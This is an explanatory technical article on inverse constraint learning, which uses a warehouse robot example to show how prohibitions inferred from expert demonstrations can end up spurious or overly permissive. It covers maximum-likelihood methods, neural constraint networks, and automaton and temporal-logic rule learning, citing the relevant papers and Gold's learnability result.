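# Spurious and overly permissive constraints learned from imperfect demonstrations

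## What does it mean to learn a prohibition from demonstrations, and how can the result be wrong?

Inverse constraint learning uses recordings of experts at work to infer which rules the experts were obeying. Each recording, called a demonstration, shows where the expert was and what the expert did at every step of one run of a task. The inferred rules, called constraints, forbid certain states, actions or sequences of events, however much reward they would bring. A robot can then follow the same rules in its own work. Many papers call the field inverse constrained reinforcement learning, and control engineers study nearly the same problem under the name constrained inverse optimal control.

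The inferred rules can be wrong in two ways. A spurious constraint forbids something that is allowed. A missing constraint is a real prohibition that the learned rules leave out, which makes them overly permissive.

Suppose a robot will soon help staff carry parcels in a warehouse. One rule there forbids crossing the wet floor, and another forbids entering the dock while a truck is reversing. The robot gets only a week of recordings of the staff at work, not the rules themselves. The staff always pass to the left of a pillar in the main aisle out of habit, although the route on the right is safe and just as short. Nobody uses the east aisle, because no order that week requires it. One person in a hurry cuts across a corner of the wet floor. No trucks arrive during the week.

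### States, actions and a limit on cost

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as which square of floor the robot stands on, what it carries and whether a truck is reversing. An action is what the robot does in a state, and a trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. The reward is a number for each step, such as a large positive one for delivering a parcel and a small negative one for every second spent. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The dynamics are the chances that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. States, actions, rewards and dynamics together make up a Markov decision process, the standard model of sequential choice.

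A constrained Markov decision process adds a second number to each step, a cost, and a limit on how much of it the robot may run up:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\epsilon$$

Here π is the policy, r is the reward, and c is the cost of taking action a in state s at step t. 𝔼 is an average over the runs that the policy produces, γ is a discount factor just below one that makes later steps count for less, and ε is the cost limit. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes soft from hard constraints. If ε is above zero, the constraint is soft, and the robot may occasionally enter a costly state as long as the average cost stays under the limit. If ε is zero and costs are never negative,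 the constraint is hard, and the robot may never enter a costly state.

Under a hard constraint, it matters only whether a state-action pair's cost is nonzero, not how large it is. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) therefore reduces the cost function to the set of state-action pairs with nonzero cost, called the unsafe set. In the warehouse, this set contains every step onto the wet floor and every step into the dock while a truck is backing up.

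### Rules about the order of events

The dock rule fits this scheme only if the robot can see the truck. Suppose it can only hear one beep when a truck starts to reverse and another when it stops. Between the beeps, the robot can't distinguish a safe dock from a dangerous one by what it currently observes. The rule now depends on what happened earlier, so a cost attached to the visible state cannot express it.

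An automaton avoids this problem. It is a machine with finitely many states that reads events one at a time and changes state as it reads. *Formal Language Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Quint, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses one to produce the cost. The method translates each step of the task into a symbol, passes the symbol to the automaton, and assigns a cost that depends on the automaton's resulting state. For the dock, three states are enough: "clear", "truck moving" and "violation". The first beep takes the machine from "clear" to "truck moving", and the second takes it back. The symbol "enters dock" changes nothing in "clear", but in "truck moving" it leads to "violation", which carries the cost. The robot then treats the automaton's current state as part of its own state, and the ordinary formula applies again. One of the paper's rules forbids jittering, defined as left, right,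 left, right or the mirror image, and the automaton for that rule tracks how much of the pattern the agent has completed.

People usually find such rules easier to write in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time. Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, give the example of a mobile robot that must wait until a traffic light turns green. Their method searches for a temporal logic formula that fits the demonstrations, converts it into an automaton and combines that with the decision process, much as above. The two papers use opposite conventions, since Quint and colleagues' automata accept the forbidden sequences, while Cho and colleagues look for a formula that accepts the experts' sequences and rejects the others. In both cases the demonstrations contain only permitted sequences, so they give little evidence about where the prohibition begins.

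### Why infer a rule, and from what

One reason to learn rules from demonstrations is that they can be hard to write down. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, give the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. An owner could easily forget to specify this rule, because no human helper would need to be told, and it is awkward to express mathematically. Other rules change with circumstances. Liu and colleagues describe cars merging on a highway, where the right gap depends on speed, traffic and weather. Drivers know this from practice, and it isn't written in any document. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, say that safety in warehouses and self-driving cars also depends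 on constraints that engineers struggle to write by hand.

The task is usually easier to state than the prohibition. Anwar and colleagues split an instruction into "do this" and "do not do that". The first half becomes the nominal reward, the task reward that the learner assumes the expert was pursuing, and the learner has to find the second half. Their cartoon example shows two bridges to a goal. The lower bridge is quicker, but in the real world a lion occupies it, and the simulator contains no lion. The expert takes the upper bridge and so does badly on the nominal reward, which is evidence that something must be wrong with the lower bridge.

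A penalty added to the reward can reproduce the same behaviour as a prohibition, but a prohibition has the advantage of still holding when the rewards change. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two routes. The short route earns 10 and passes through a state that the expert avoids. The long route earns 9, and the expert always takes it. Either a prohibition on the state or a penalty of 1.5, which lowers the short route's reward to 8.5, would explain the expert's choice. In a new setting where the long route earns only 8, a robot that learned the prohibition still takes the long route, but a robot that learned the penalty goes through the state because 8.5 is more than 8. The same property makes a false constraint so damaging, because the robot obeys it however large the reward for breaking it.

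Nearly every method receives the nominal reward along with the demonstrations. Liu and colleagues note that without it, many combinations of reward and constraint would explain the same behaviour. Methods differ more in how much information about the dynamics they require, and in whether they need any data besides the expert demonstrations. The early method in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) uses the equations of motion, while later methods need only a simulator or less.

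| Method | Dynamics | Behaviour data beyond the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | known equations | none recorded; the method computes cheaper trajectories itself |
| Anwar and colleagues | a simulator, no equations | trial runs in the simulator |
| ICSDICE, an offline method from 2024 | not needed as equations | a fixed dataset that may include violations |
| Zhang and colleagues | a model fitted to the demonstrations | none recorded; the fitted model generates better-paying alternatives |

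Even informative demonstrations can leave the prohibition undetermined. Chou and colleagues counted the possibilities on a five-by-five grid. Each square is either safe or unsafe, which gives 2²⁵ candidate unsafe sets, about 33.5 million. Four demonstrations together cross seventeen squares, showing that those are safe. Each of the other eight could be safe or unsafe, so 2⁸ = 256 candidates remain. Chou and colleagues then assume that the expert passed up every shorter route because it broke a rule, which cuts the 256 candidates to 3. No further task on that grid could distinguish these three, given that the experts minimise path length. An algorithm must still return an answer, and a common tie-breaker is to choose the smallest unsafe set that explains the behaviour. This is a reasonable guess, but the true unsafe set may be larger.

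### Spurious and missing constraints

Let U be the true unsafe set and Û the learned one. The spurious part, Û \ U, is everything the learned rule forbids but the true rule allows, and the missing part, U \ Û, is everything the true rule forbids but the learned rule allows. The learner has no access to U, so it cannot compute either part.

Researchers use different terms for the same distinction. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (Peng and Billard, 2024) defines a true constraint set and a learned one, which contains every state-action pair that a neural network scores at 0.5 or below. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025) maps the errors in an obstacle set learned from a seven-jointed robot arm as false positives and false negatives. "Spurious"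 and "missing" are clearer here, because the meaning of "false positive" and "false negative" depends on which label counts as positive. In a search for obstacles, a positive is an obstacle, whereas the "positive" examples in Peng and Billard's title are the safe ones.

Spurious constraints reduce performance, while missing ones make the robot less safe, as the formula shows. Suppose the constraint is hard and the robot obeys Û perfectly. If Û contains all of U and some extra, the robot never does anything forbidden, but it has fewer policies to choose from, so it can at most match the reward of a robot that obeys U and will often get less. In a bad case, no allowed route to the goal remains. If Û leaves out part of U, the robot may get more reward than any robot that obeys U could, by doing something forbidden.

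Either error is easy to avoid on its own. An algorithm that forbids everything the experts did not do misses no real constraint, provided the experts violated none. Kim and colleagues describe a method of roughly this type, which allows only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour, but object that a robot restricted in this way cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. An algorithm that forbids nothing learns no spurious constraints but misses every real one. Practical methods fall between these extremes. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, say their method aims to balance being conservative against making high-reward trajectories more likely at the risk of unsafe steps.

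A learned rule can have both faults at once, because the behaviour it wrongly forbids and the behaviour it wrongly allows are separate sets, and both can be large. Liu and colleagues use the following distance between cars as an example of a rule that can be too conservative or dangerously lax depending on conditions. A fixed minimum of 20 metres, the figure in their survey's highway benchmark, forbids safe gaps in slow, dense traffic and allows unsafe ones at high speed in the rain. Changing the number reduces one error but increases the other, because the correct distance varies with conditions.

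Kim and colleagues think exact recovery of U is the wrong target on realistic problems, because it needs such strong assumptions. They prove that, if the true rule is among the candidates, their training procedure finds a constraint under which the robot earns at least as much reward as the expert, and the amount by which its violations exceed the expert's shrinks towards zero with more rounds of training. This seems sufficient for a robot that repeats the demonstrated task. But the guarantee covers only that task, and Kim and colleagues warn that a constraint forbidding everything the expert left undone would probably generalise poorly to a new reward. People mostly learn constraints to reuse them, so a mismatch between Û and U still matters.

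### Four causes in one warehouse

The habit at the pillar produces a spurious constraint. Both ways round are equally short, so a robot that follows only the reward would go right about half the time, but the staff never do. An algorithm that looks for high-reward behaviour the experts avoided would treat the right-hand side of the pillar much like the lion's bridge, and the recordings contain nothing to show that the staff had no reason for avoiding it.

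The empty east aisle is a gap in coverage, the share of allowed behaviour that the demonstrations visit. The error that can result depends on how the algorithm treats unvisited places by default. If it treats them as forbidden, the aisle becomes a spurious constraint. That is the only error the aisle can produce in this building, because it is safe. If there were a hole in its floor, an algorithm that treats unvisited places as allowed would miss a real prohibition. Gaps like this are normal, yet Liu and colleagues list only six of the eighteen methods they tabulate under partial coverage and the other twelve under full coverage.

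The clipped corner is noise, and it produces a missing constraint. The method in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) picks the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable, and it requires that no demonstration contain a violation. Chou and colleagues' grid likewise marks as allowed every square that a demonstration crosses. One careless step therefore permanently removes that corner from the learned constraints. How much of the prohibition is lost depends on how the algorithm represents it. An algorithm that labels squares one by one loses only that square, but one that has a single "wet floor" feature can lose the entire prohibition from the same step.

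The algorithm misses the dock rule because no truck was in the yard during the recordings. A constraint is binding when it changes what the expert does, because the expert would get more reward by breaking it. The dock rule was never binding, so staff walked in and out whenever they liked, and the recordings would look the same if the rule did not exist. The recordings lack data on the dock with a truck present, just as they lack data on the east aisle, but the resulting errors are opposite. A cautious algorithm closes the aisle because staff never visited it, whereas an algorithm that ignores trucks when it describes a state will mark the dock as safe at all hours because staff visited it constantly.

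Put together, for an algorithm that labels squares one by one, treats unvisited squares as forbidden and takes no account of trucks:

$$\hat U\setminus U=\{\text{right of the pillar, east aisle}\}$$

$$U\setminus\hat U=\{\text{clipped corner, dock while a truck reverses}\}$$

The two errors can also combine. Suppose someone leaves a pallet to the left of the pillar. The robot could safely pass on the right or detour through the east aisle, but the learned rule forbids both. If the only other route crosses the clipped corner, the robot drives over the wet floor without breaking any rule it has learned.

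## How does an algorithm infer a prohibition from what experts did not do?

Recordings in which nobody crosses the wet floor are evidence of a rule only if people would otherwise have crossed it. An algorithm must therefore predict how the staff would behave without the rule and compare that with what they did. Scobee and Sastry's *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* turned this comparison into a calculation, and many later methods build on it.

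### Predicting behaviour without the rule

The prediction comes from a model that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008 for learning rewards. It makes the probability of a run proportional to the exponential of the run's total reward:

$$P(\xi)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_{\xi'}e^{R(\xi')}$$

Here ξ is a run and R(ξ) is its total reward. Z is the sum of the exponentials over every possible run, which normalises the probabilities so that they total one. People who fit this model are noisily optimal, meaning they usually choose good runs but sometimes choose worse ones. A multiplier on the reward, β, sets the amount of noise. When β is zero, people act at random, and as it grows they approach perfect optimisers. Scobee and Sastry fold β into the reward. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still uses the model and justifies it as the most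 random distribution that matches the expert's average behaviour, so that it assumes nothing else.

Suppose a packer can reach a shelf in 10 seconds across the wet floor, 11 seconds by the main aisle or 13 seconds by the east aisle, and each second reduces the reward by one unit. Only the differences in reward matter, so the routes have weights of 1, e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37 and e⁻³ ≈ 0.05. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.42, gives predicted shares of 71%, 26% and 3.5%. If we leave out the colleague who cut the corner, everyone in the recordings takes the main aisle.

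A prohibition C removes every run that breaks it. The remaining runs keep their weights, but the normalising sum shrinks to Z(C), so each becomes more probable. Forbidding the wet floor cuts the sum from 1.42 to 0.42 and raises the main aisle's share from 26% to 88%. Forbidding the east aisle instead raises that share only to 27%, so the wet-floor rule is a much better explanation of what the staff did.

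### Choosing the rule that explains the most

For a set D of N independent demonstrations, the probabilities multiply:

$$P(D\mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{\xi\in D}e^{R(\xi)}\,\mathbb{1}[\xi\text{ obeys }C]$$

The last factor is 1 if the run obeys C and 0 if it does not. A candidate that forbids anything in any demonstration therefore makes the whole product zero. For all other candidates, the rewards in the product are the same, and only Z(C) differs. The best constraint has the smallest Z(C), so it removes the most predicted probability without excluding a demonstration. If every candidate was equally plausible beforehand, this constraint is also the most probable one given the demonstrations.

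Scobee and Sastry wanted to rank possible prohibitions. They found that the earlier method of Chou and colleagues offers no principled way to decide which part of a higher-reward route is most likely to be forbidden. The likelihood lets them compare, on one scale, bans on a state, on an action anywhere, and on a feature such as floor colour.

The same calculation also favours false rules. If five recordings all follow the main aisle, their joint probability is about 0.1% with no rule, 53% with the wet floor forbidden, and 100% with the east aisle forbidden as well. The ban on the east aisle is spurious, but it improves the fit. Scobee and Sastry warn that if any set of state-action pairs can be a candidate constraint, the optimal one forbids every pair absent from the demonstrations. A better search would not help, because forbidding all those pairs is the correct solution to the problem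 as posed.

Scobee and Sastry discuss several ways to limit the candidate constraints. An engineer who knows the system can supply a library of plausible rules. Another option is to subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint, but then the algorithm has to compare combinations of rules. A nine-by-nine grid with eight moves and two floor colours has 91 simple rules and 2⁹¹, or about 2.5 × 10²⁷, combinations. Scobee and Sastry instead add simple rules one at a time.

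### Adding one rule at a time

Their greedy algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute how a noisily optimal agent would behave under the rules found so far. At the start there are none.
2. For each candidate rule, compute the share of predicted runs that would break it at least once.
3. Discard every candidate that any demonstration breaks, and pick the remaining one with the largest share.
4. Measure how much closer this rule would bring the predicted runs to the recorded ones. If the improvement does not exceed a threshold, stop without adding the rule.
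5. Otherwise add the rule and return to step 1.

The distance in step 4 is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Scobee and Sastry use it instead of the likelihood because the likelihood changes with the number of demonstrations even when each one is equally probable.

When the algorithm chooses two rules greedily, they remove at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would remove. For any number of rules, the figure is at least 63% of what the best set of that size would remove. This guarantee does not show that the rules are correct, because a spurious rule can also remove a lot of probability.

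### How much evidence one unvisited place provides

Let p be the share of predicted runs that pass through some place, and suppose no demonstration goes there. Forbidding the place removes exactly that share of the normalising sum, as Stocking, McPherson and colleagues (2021), in *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference*, derive:

$$Z_{\text{new}}=Z_{\text{old}}\,(1-p)$$

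The log-likelihood contains the term −N ln Z, and nothing else in it changes. So the gain from forbidding the place is

$$-N\ln Z_{\text{new}}+N\ln Z_{\text{old}}=N\ln\frac{1}{1-p}$$

The gain is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the likelihood by e, about 2.7. If the place were allowed and the prediction were right, N independent runs would all miss it with probability (1−p)ᴺ, and the gain measures how surprising that would be.

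Stocking and colleagues also turn this into a probability that the rule is real, assuming there is at most one rule and that the algorithm has picked the right candidate. With a prior probability q, Bayes' rule gives q / (q + (1−p)ᴺ(1−q)). (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which must be a slip.) For 20 demonstrations and a prior of 1%, the numbers are:

| Predicted visit probability p | Gain in nats | Likelihood multiplied by | Probability that the rule is real |
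|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.1 | 1,253 | 93% |
| 0.1 | 2.1 | 8.2 | 7.7% |
| 0.01 | 0.20 | 1.2 | 1.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 1.0% |

If none of 20 recordings crosses a place, that is strong evidence of a prohibition when almost a third of runs would be expected to cross it if it were allowed, but practically no evidence when only one run in a thousand would. In the second case, it would take about 7,100 recordings without a crossing to provide as much evidence as 20 do in the first.

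The stopping threshold applies to the drop in KL divergence from adding a rule. This drop equals the gain per demonstration, ln(1/(1−p)), so it does not depend on the number of demonstrations, N. A threshold of 0.1 therefore accepts any candidate rule that no demonstration breaks and whose p is above roughly 9.5%, however few demonstrations there are. A single demonstration is enough to forbid a place with p = 0.3, although the likelihood then rises only by a factor of 1.4. More demonstrations help by giving the experts more chances to visit an allowed place, which removes it from the list of candidates. If p is 0.1 and the place is allowed, the chance that every demonstration misses it is 59% with five demonstrations and almost zero with 100.

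In the warehouse, the algorithm first considers the wet floor, with p = 71%, and rightly forbids it. It then recomputes its predictions. Because packers can no longer cross the wet floor, the east aisle's predicted share rises from 3.5% to 12%. The possible gain there rises from 0.04 to 0.13 per recording, which is above the threshold of 0.1, so the algorithm wrongly forbids the east aisle too. If the model described the staff accurately, this would happen with 53% of sets of five recordings and 8% of sets of 20.

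These results depend on p, which comes from the model and not from the recordings. If the model assumed that each second mattered twice as much to the staff, the east aisle's predicted share after the first ban would be 1.8% instead of 12%, and the algorithm would stop with only the correct rule, given the same recordings. The problem is worse at the pillar. With p = 0.5 for the right-hand side, 20 recordings that all pass on the left provide 13.9 nats of evidence for a ban on the right, a factor of about a million. The arithmetic is correct, but 0.5 is the wrong prediction for people who pass on the left out of habit.

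A poor model of the dynamics can also distort p. Stocking and colleagues applied the method to a simulated pendulum by dividing its angles and speeds into cells, with 100 candidate regions of which one was forbidden. With suitable settings, the forbidden region ranked among the five most likely after nine demonstrations, even in a rather coarse model. But when they combined the coarsest cells with time steps of 0.2 seconds, the modelled pendulum often could not reach a new cell within one step and wrongly stayed where it was, and the inference did poorly. They also advise using candidate regions of equal size, because more of the predicted runs pass through a larger region, which can rank first for that reason alone.

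The exponential model is exact only if each action has one certain outcome. When outcomes are random, it weights whole runs by reward as though the agent could choose the outcomes. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaces it with a version that separates the agent's choices from chance outcomes, without increasing computational complexity.

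### False rules on a nine-by-nine grid

Scobee and Sastry tested the greedy algorithm on a grid of 81 squares. The agent must travel from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving to any of the eight neighbouring squares at each step, and gets a higher reward for shorter routes. Some squares are green or blue, and the hidden rules include bans on a colour, on moves and on particular squares. For the main result, the algorithm received 100 demonstrations and used a threshold of 0.1. It selected a ban on a colour, then one on a move, then bans on squares. These matched the real rules, but the algorithm missed one forbidden diagonal move.

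They then varied the number of demonstrations and the threshold, averaging each result over ten independent sets of demonstrations. Their false-positive rate, the share of inferred rules that are not real, fell with more demonstrations and rose with lower thresholds, as the formula predicts. At a threshold of 0.001, for instance, the algorithm would accept any unbroken candidate with p above 0.1%. An allowed square that 1% of runs should cross has a 90% chance of never being crossed in ten recordings and a 37% chance of never being crossed in 100, so the algorithm could easily accept false rules at that threshold.

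With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the KL divergence became very small, indicating a close fit, but many of the inferred rules were false. So few demonstrations contain only a few different runs, and an algorithm can match them closely by forbidding nearly everything else. A good fit therefore can't show that the rules are right, and with little data it may be a sign that they are wrong. Scobee and Sastry chose a threshold of 0.1 as a compromise between false rules and poor fit.

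These conditions are favourable because Scobee and Sastry drew the demonstrations from the same noisily optimal model that the algorithm uses for its predictions. The values of p were therefore about as accurate as they could be, and the false rules came only from chance and the threshold. Demonstrations from real people, such as the walkers in the paper's other experiment, also introduce errors in p.

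*Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2022) repeated the grid test with a method that learns a penalty for each square, move and colour and converts it into a probability that the thing is forbidden. Comparing this method with the greedy algorithm required a cutoff probability for calling something a ban. A cutoff of 0.6 worked best overall and matched or beat the greedy algorithm. Cutoffs above 0.7 produced fewer false rules but fit the demonstrations worse, because the method then left out too many rules. Choosing the cutoff therefore involves the same compromise as in the greedy algorithm. Both papers count only false positives. Glazier and colleagues defend this by arguing that no method could detect a blocked square that no reasonable path approaches. That is a fair point about the method, but it leaves missing constraints out of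 the score.

### A neural network instead of a list

The greedy algorithm needs a list of candidate constraints and a model of the dynamics. No one can write out that list for a robot with continuous joint angles, because it has infinitely many states. Anwar and colleagues replaced the list with a neural network ζ that takes a state and an action and returns a number between 0 (forbidden) and 1 (allowed). The product of these numbers along a run replaces the yes-or-no factor in the likelihood.

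Training alternates between two jobs. A reinforcement learning algorithm finds a policy that earns as much reward as it can while respecting the current network. The network then changes in the direction

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{demonstrations}}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)\;-\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{policy's runs}}\nabla\log\zeta(\tau)$$

where τ is a run, M is the number of runs sampled from the policy, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights. The first term pushes ζ up wherever the experts went, and the second pushes it down wherever the policy went. If both go somewhere equally often, the two roughly cancel. If only the policy goes there, ζ falls towards 0 and the place becomes forbidden. The policy's sampled runs do the work that p did in the grid. Finding a new policy after every change would be slow, so Anwar and colleagues reuse older runs with corrected weights, and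 stop updating once the old and new policies have drifted too far apart.

The warning about unlimited candidates applies here with full force, because a flexible network can represent almost any set. Anwar and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the objective:

$$\delta\sum_{\tau}\,|1-\zeta(\tau)|$$

The sum covers the demonstrations and the policy's runs, and δ, which was 0.5 or 0.6 in the experiments, sets the penalty's strength. A run that the network fully allows adds nothing to the penalty, and a run that it fully forbids adds δ. The network should therefore forbid something only if the improvement in likelihood outweighs the added penalty. This is meant to keep the unsafe set small.

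The penalty only roughly measures the size of the unsafe set, though. Since ζ(τ) is a product, one step with a score of 0.01 brings the sum's term for that run to 0.99, and a second such step brings it to 0.9999. Once a run contains one forbidden step, forbidding the rest adds almost nothing to the penalty, so the formula does little to isolate the step that actually broke the rule. States outside both sets of runs do not enter the sum. Once the policy has learned to avoid a falsely forbidden place, its runs no longer go there, so training has little left to correct the mistake with.

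Overlap between the two sets of runs can also produce false rules. A good policy visits many of the same safe states as the experts, so the two terms push the network in opposite directions on those states. Liu and colleagues say that this slows training and can lead the network to misclassify safe states. Peng and Billard's method avoids some of the conflict by picking out the most reliably unsafe states before training the classifier.

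Anwar and colleagues tested their method on two simulated robots, a two-legged "half-cheetah" and a four-legged "ant", that earn reward for distance in any direction. Both move backwards more easily, and the hidden rule forbids going back more than three units. Policies trained with the learned constraint performed as well as the experts. Policies from a comparison method based on imitation learning did too, but that method's constraint proved far too broad when the researchers transferred it to other robots. Matching the experts on the original task is therefore a poor measure of how much a network wrongly forbids. The ablation experiments switched off the reuse of old runs and the early stopping, but not the size penalty, so they don't measure how much the penalty helps.

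In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested a neural maximum-likelihood method on five simulated robots. The trained policy never broke the hidden rule with the ant, but broke it in 40% of runs with the half-cheetah and 88% with a swimming robot. It's hard to say how much the learned constraint is to blame because, as they caution, training can produce a policy that violates even a correctly learned rule.

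### Alternatives that beat the expert

Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 method, which does not use visit probabilities, assumes that the expert's run is the best one the rules permit. A new run can be made by replacing a few consecutive actions at any point in the expert's run and then continuing as well as the rules permit. If the new run earns more total reward than the expert's, at least one of the replaced steps must have broken a rule, because otherwise the new run would be permitted and better than the best permitted run.

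In the warehouse, this argument implies a prohibition only on the wet floor. The east aisle is slower than the main one, and the right-hand side of the pillar is exactly as fast as the left, so neither beats what the staff did. But if the right-hand side were even half a second faster, or the learner merely thought it was, the same argument would lead the learner to treat the staff's habit of passing on the left as proof of a rule.

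The learner has to estimate where other actions would lead and how much reward they would earn. Zhang and colleagues do this by randomly perturbing the expert's actions and predicting the results with a fitted model of the dynamics. They keep the alternatives that appear to beat the expert and train a neural network to mark them as unsafe. They describe their assumptions as sufficient conditions that they don't expect to hold exactly. Their proof establishes only that at least one step in an alternative is forbidden, but the training raises the average unsafe score over all the steps, which could teach the network to mark safe steps as unsafe. Zhang and colleagues report that a large share of the states in the selected alternatives are in fact unsafe, and they prefer the average because it gives the network more to learn from.

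On four two-dimensional mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true unsafe sets, |Û ∩ U| / |Û ∪ U|, which both spurious and missing constraints reduce. Their method averaged 0.707, against 0.425 for ICSDICE, even though ICSDICE also learned from its extra dataset. This is a large improvement in locating the unsafe positions, but it is weaker evidence that the method gets the size of the unsafe set right, because they marked the highest-scoring 15% of positions as unsafe for every method.

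## Why do many automata and temporal-logic rules fit the same demonstrations?

Rules about order leave even more room for error than rules about places. With only three kinds of event, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible ten-event runs. A rule may forbid any subset of these runs, and a week of recordings might include just a few dozen of them.

Temporal logic builds such rules from a few operators, which *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) defines as follows. "Always a" (**G** a) means that a holds now and at every later step. "Eventually a" (**F** a) means that a holds now or at some later step. "a until b" (a **U** b) means that b happens at some point and a holds at every step before it.

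Suppose warehouse staff must scan a parcel before they drop it on the conveyor. With ¬ for "not", the obvious formula is ¬drop **U** scan. But "until" also requires a scan to happen eventually, so a run in which nobody touches a parcel would break the rule. A pure prohibition needs an exception, with ∨ for "or":

$$(\neg\text{drop}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{scan})\ \lor\ \mathbf{G}\,\neg\text{drop}$$

Software can translate any such formula into an automaton. The automaton for this formula has three states. It starts in "waiting", where a pick changes nothing, a scan leads to "scanned" and a drop leads to "violation". It never leaves "scanned" or "violation", and it accepts any run that does not end in "violation". The reverse translation is not always possible because, as *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) points out, formulas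 on finite runs express only part of what automata can. For instance, a two-state automaton can accept exactly the runs with an even number of scans, but no formula in this logic can describe that set of runs.

### Every recording reads pick, scan, drop

Suppose the staff do the same thing every time, so each recording reads pick, scan, drop. A candidate rule fits the data if it accepts that one sequence. Here are five that do, each tighter than the one above it:

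| Rule | States needed | Three-event runs allowed, out of 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything is allowed | 1 | 27 |
| No drop before the first scan | 3 | 14 |
| The same, and no scan before the first pick | 4 | 5 |
| Only complete cycles of pick, scan, drop | 4 | 1 |
| Only a single pick, scan, drop | 5 | 1 |

The real rule is in the second row. The top row misses it, and the three lower rows add spurious constraints. The last row, for example, forbids staff from handling a second parcel in the same run.

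Two rules fit any set of demonstrations: one that allows everything, and one that accepts exactly those demonstrations and nothing else. Roy and colleagues call the problem ill-posed for this reason. An algorithm that looks for the most concise rule returns the first, which is useless, and one that looks for the smallest accepted set returns the second. Engineers who mine rules from software logs face the same choice, as do Cho and colleagues in the formula search they published in 2025.

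### A cap on the number of states

Florent Avellaneda and Alexandre Petrenko proposed a compromise in 2018, and Roy and colleagues adopt it. An engineer sets a cap on the number of states. The algorithm then looks for an automaton within the cap that accepts every recording and is "language-minimal", meaning that no other automaton within the cap fits the recordings and accepts only part of the same set. For the pick-scan-drop data, the cap largely determines the answer:

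| Cap | A rule the algorithm may return | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is allowed | Misses the real rule |
| 2 | The run must end in an odd number of drops | Allows a lone unscanned drop, forbids two drops after a scan |
| 3 | Any number of picks, one scan, any number of drops | Forbids a second scan |
| 4 | Only complete cycles of pick, scan, drop | Forbids picking two parcels before scanning |
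| 5 or more | Only a single pick, scan, drop | Forbids a second parcel |

Although the two-state rule looks absurd, it is a valid answer because no two-state automaton that accepts the recordings accepts only a strict subset of the sequences this rule accepts.

With four states, several answers are equally legitimate. The tightest rule needs five states: one for the start, one after each of the three events, and one for violations. To save a state, the algorithm can merge two of the first four. Merging the start with the state after the drop gives the repeated cycle in the table. Merging the state after the pick with the state after the scan gives a different rule, which requires a pick, then zero or more scans, then a drop, and so lets an unscanned parcel through. All six possible mergers are language-minimal, and two of them lose the scanning requirement. Roy and colleagues acknowledge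 that several solutions can exist, and their algorithm returns only one.

No cap produces the real rule from these recordings. It needs three states, but with three states the algorithm can already find something tighter.

The two kinds of learner treat events that never appear in the data in opposite ways. Suppose the warehouse has a scale and nobody uses it that week. A learner that looks for short rules leaves weighing out of the rule, so staff may weigh parcels whenever they like. A learner that looks for the smallest accepted set sends weighing straight to the violation state, because this shrinks the set and needs no extra states once a violation state exists. Even with a cap of two states, this learner can still return the rule "never weigh anything".

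Such a ban adds more to a rule's size when the rule is written as a formula. Roy and colleagues measure a formula's size by its number of distinct subformulas, so ¬drop **U** scan has size 4, **G** ¬weigh has size 3, and joining them with "and" gives 8. If the size limit is 7, the learner can return either formula but not both joined in this way. If an engineer builds the list of possible events from the recordings, weighing is accidentally left off, and the learned rule does not cover it at all.

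### What Gold and Angluin proved

More data would help, but there is a limit to what permitted runs alone can establish, as E. Mark Gold showed in *Language identification in the limit* (1967). In Gold's set-up, permitted sequences arrive one after another, and every permitted sequence eventually appears. The learner names a rule after each one. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right rule and never changes its answer, even if it cannot tell that it has settled. Gold proved that no learner can succeed on every rule in a collection that contains all finite sets of sequences and at least one infinite set. This result applies to automata, which can represent every finite set and some infinite ones.

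Suppose a learner must infer how many parcels a packer may drop in one run. The candidate rules are "at most one", "at most two" and so on, plus "no limit". A teacher shows runs with up to one drop until the learner chooses "at most one", which it must eventually do if it is able to learn that rule. The teacher then adds runs with two drops until the learner chooses "at most two", and so on. The learner keeps changing its answer forever, even though the full series of runs is a valid demonstration of "no limit". Adding labeled examples of forbidden runs removes this obstacle, because a run marked as having too many drops shows that a limit exists.

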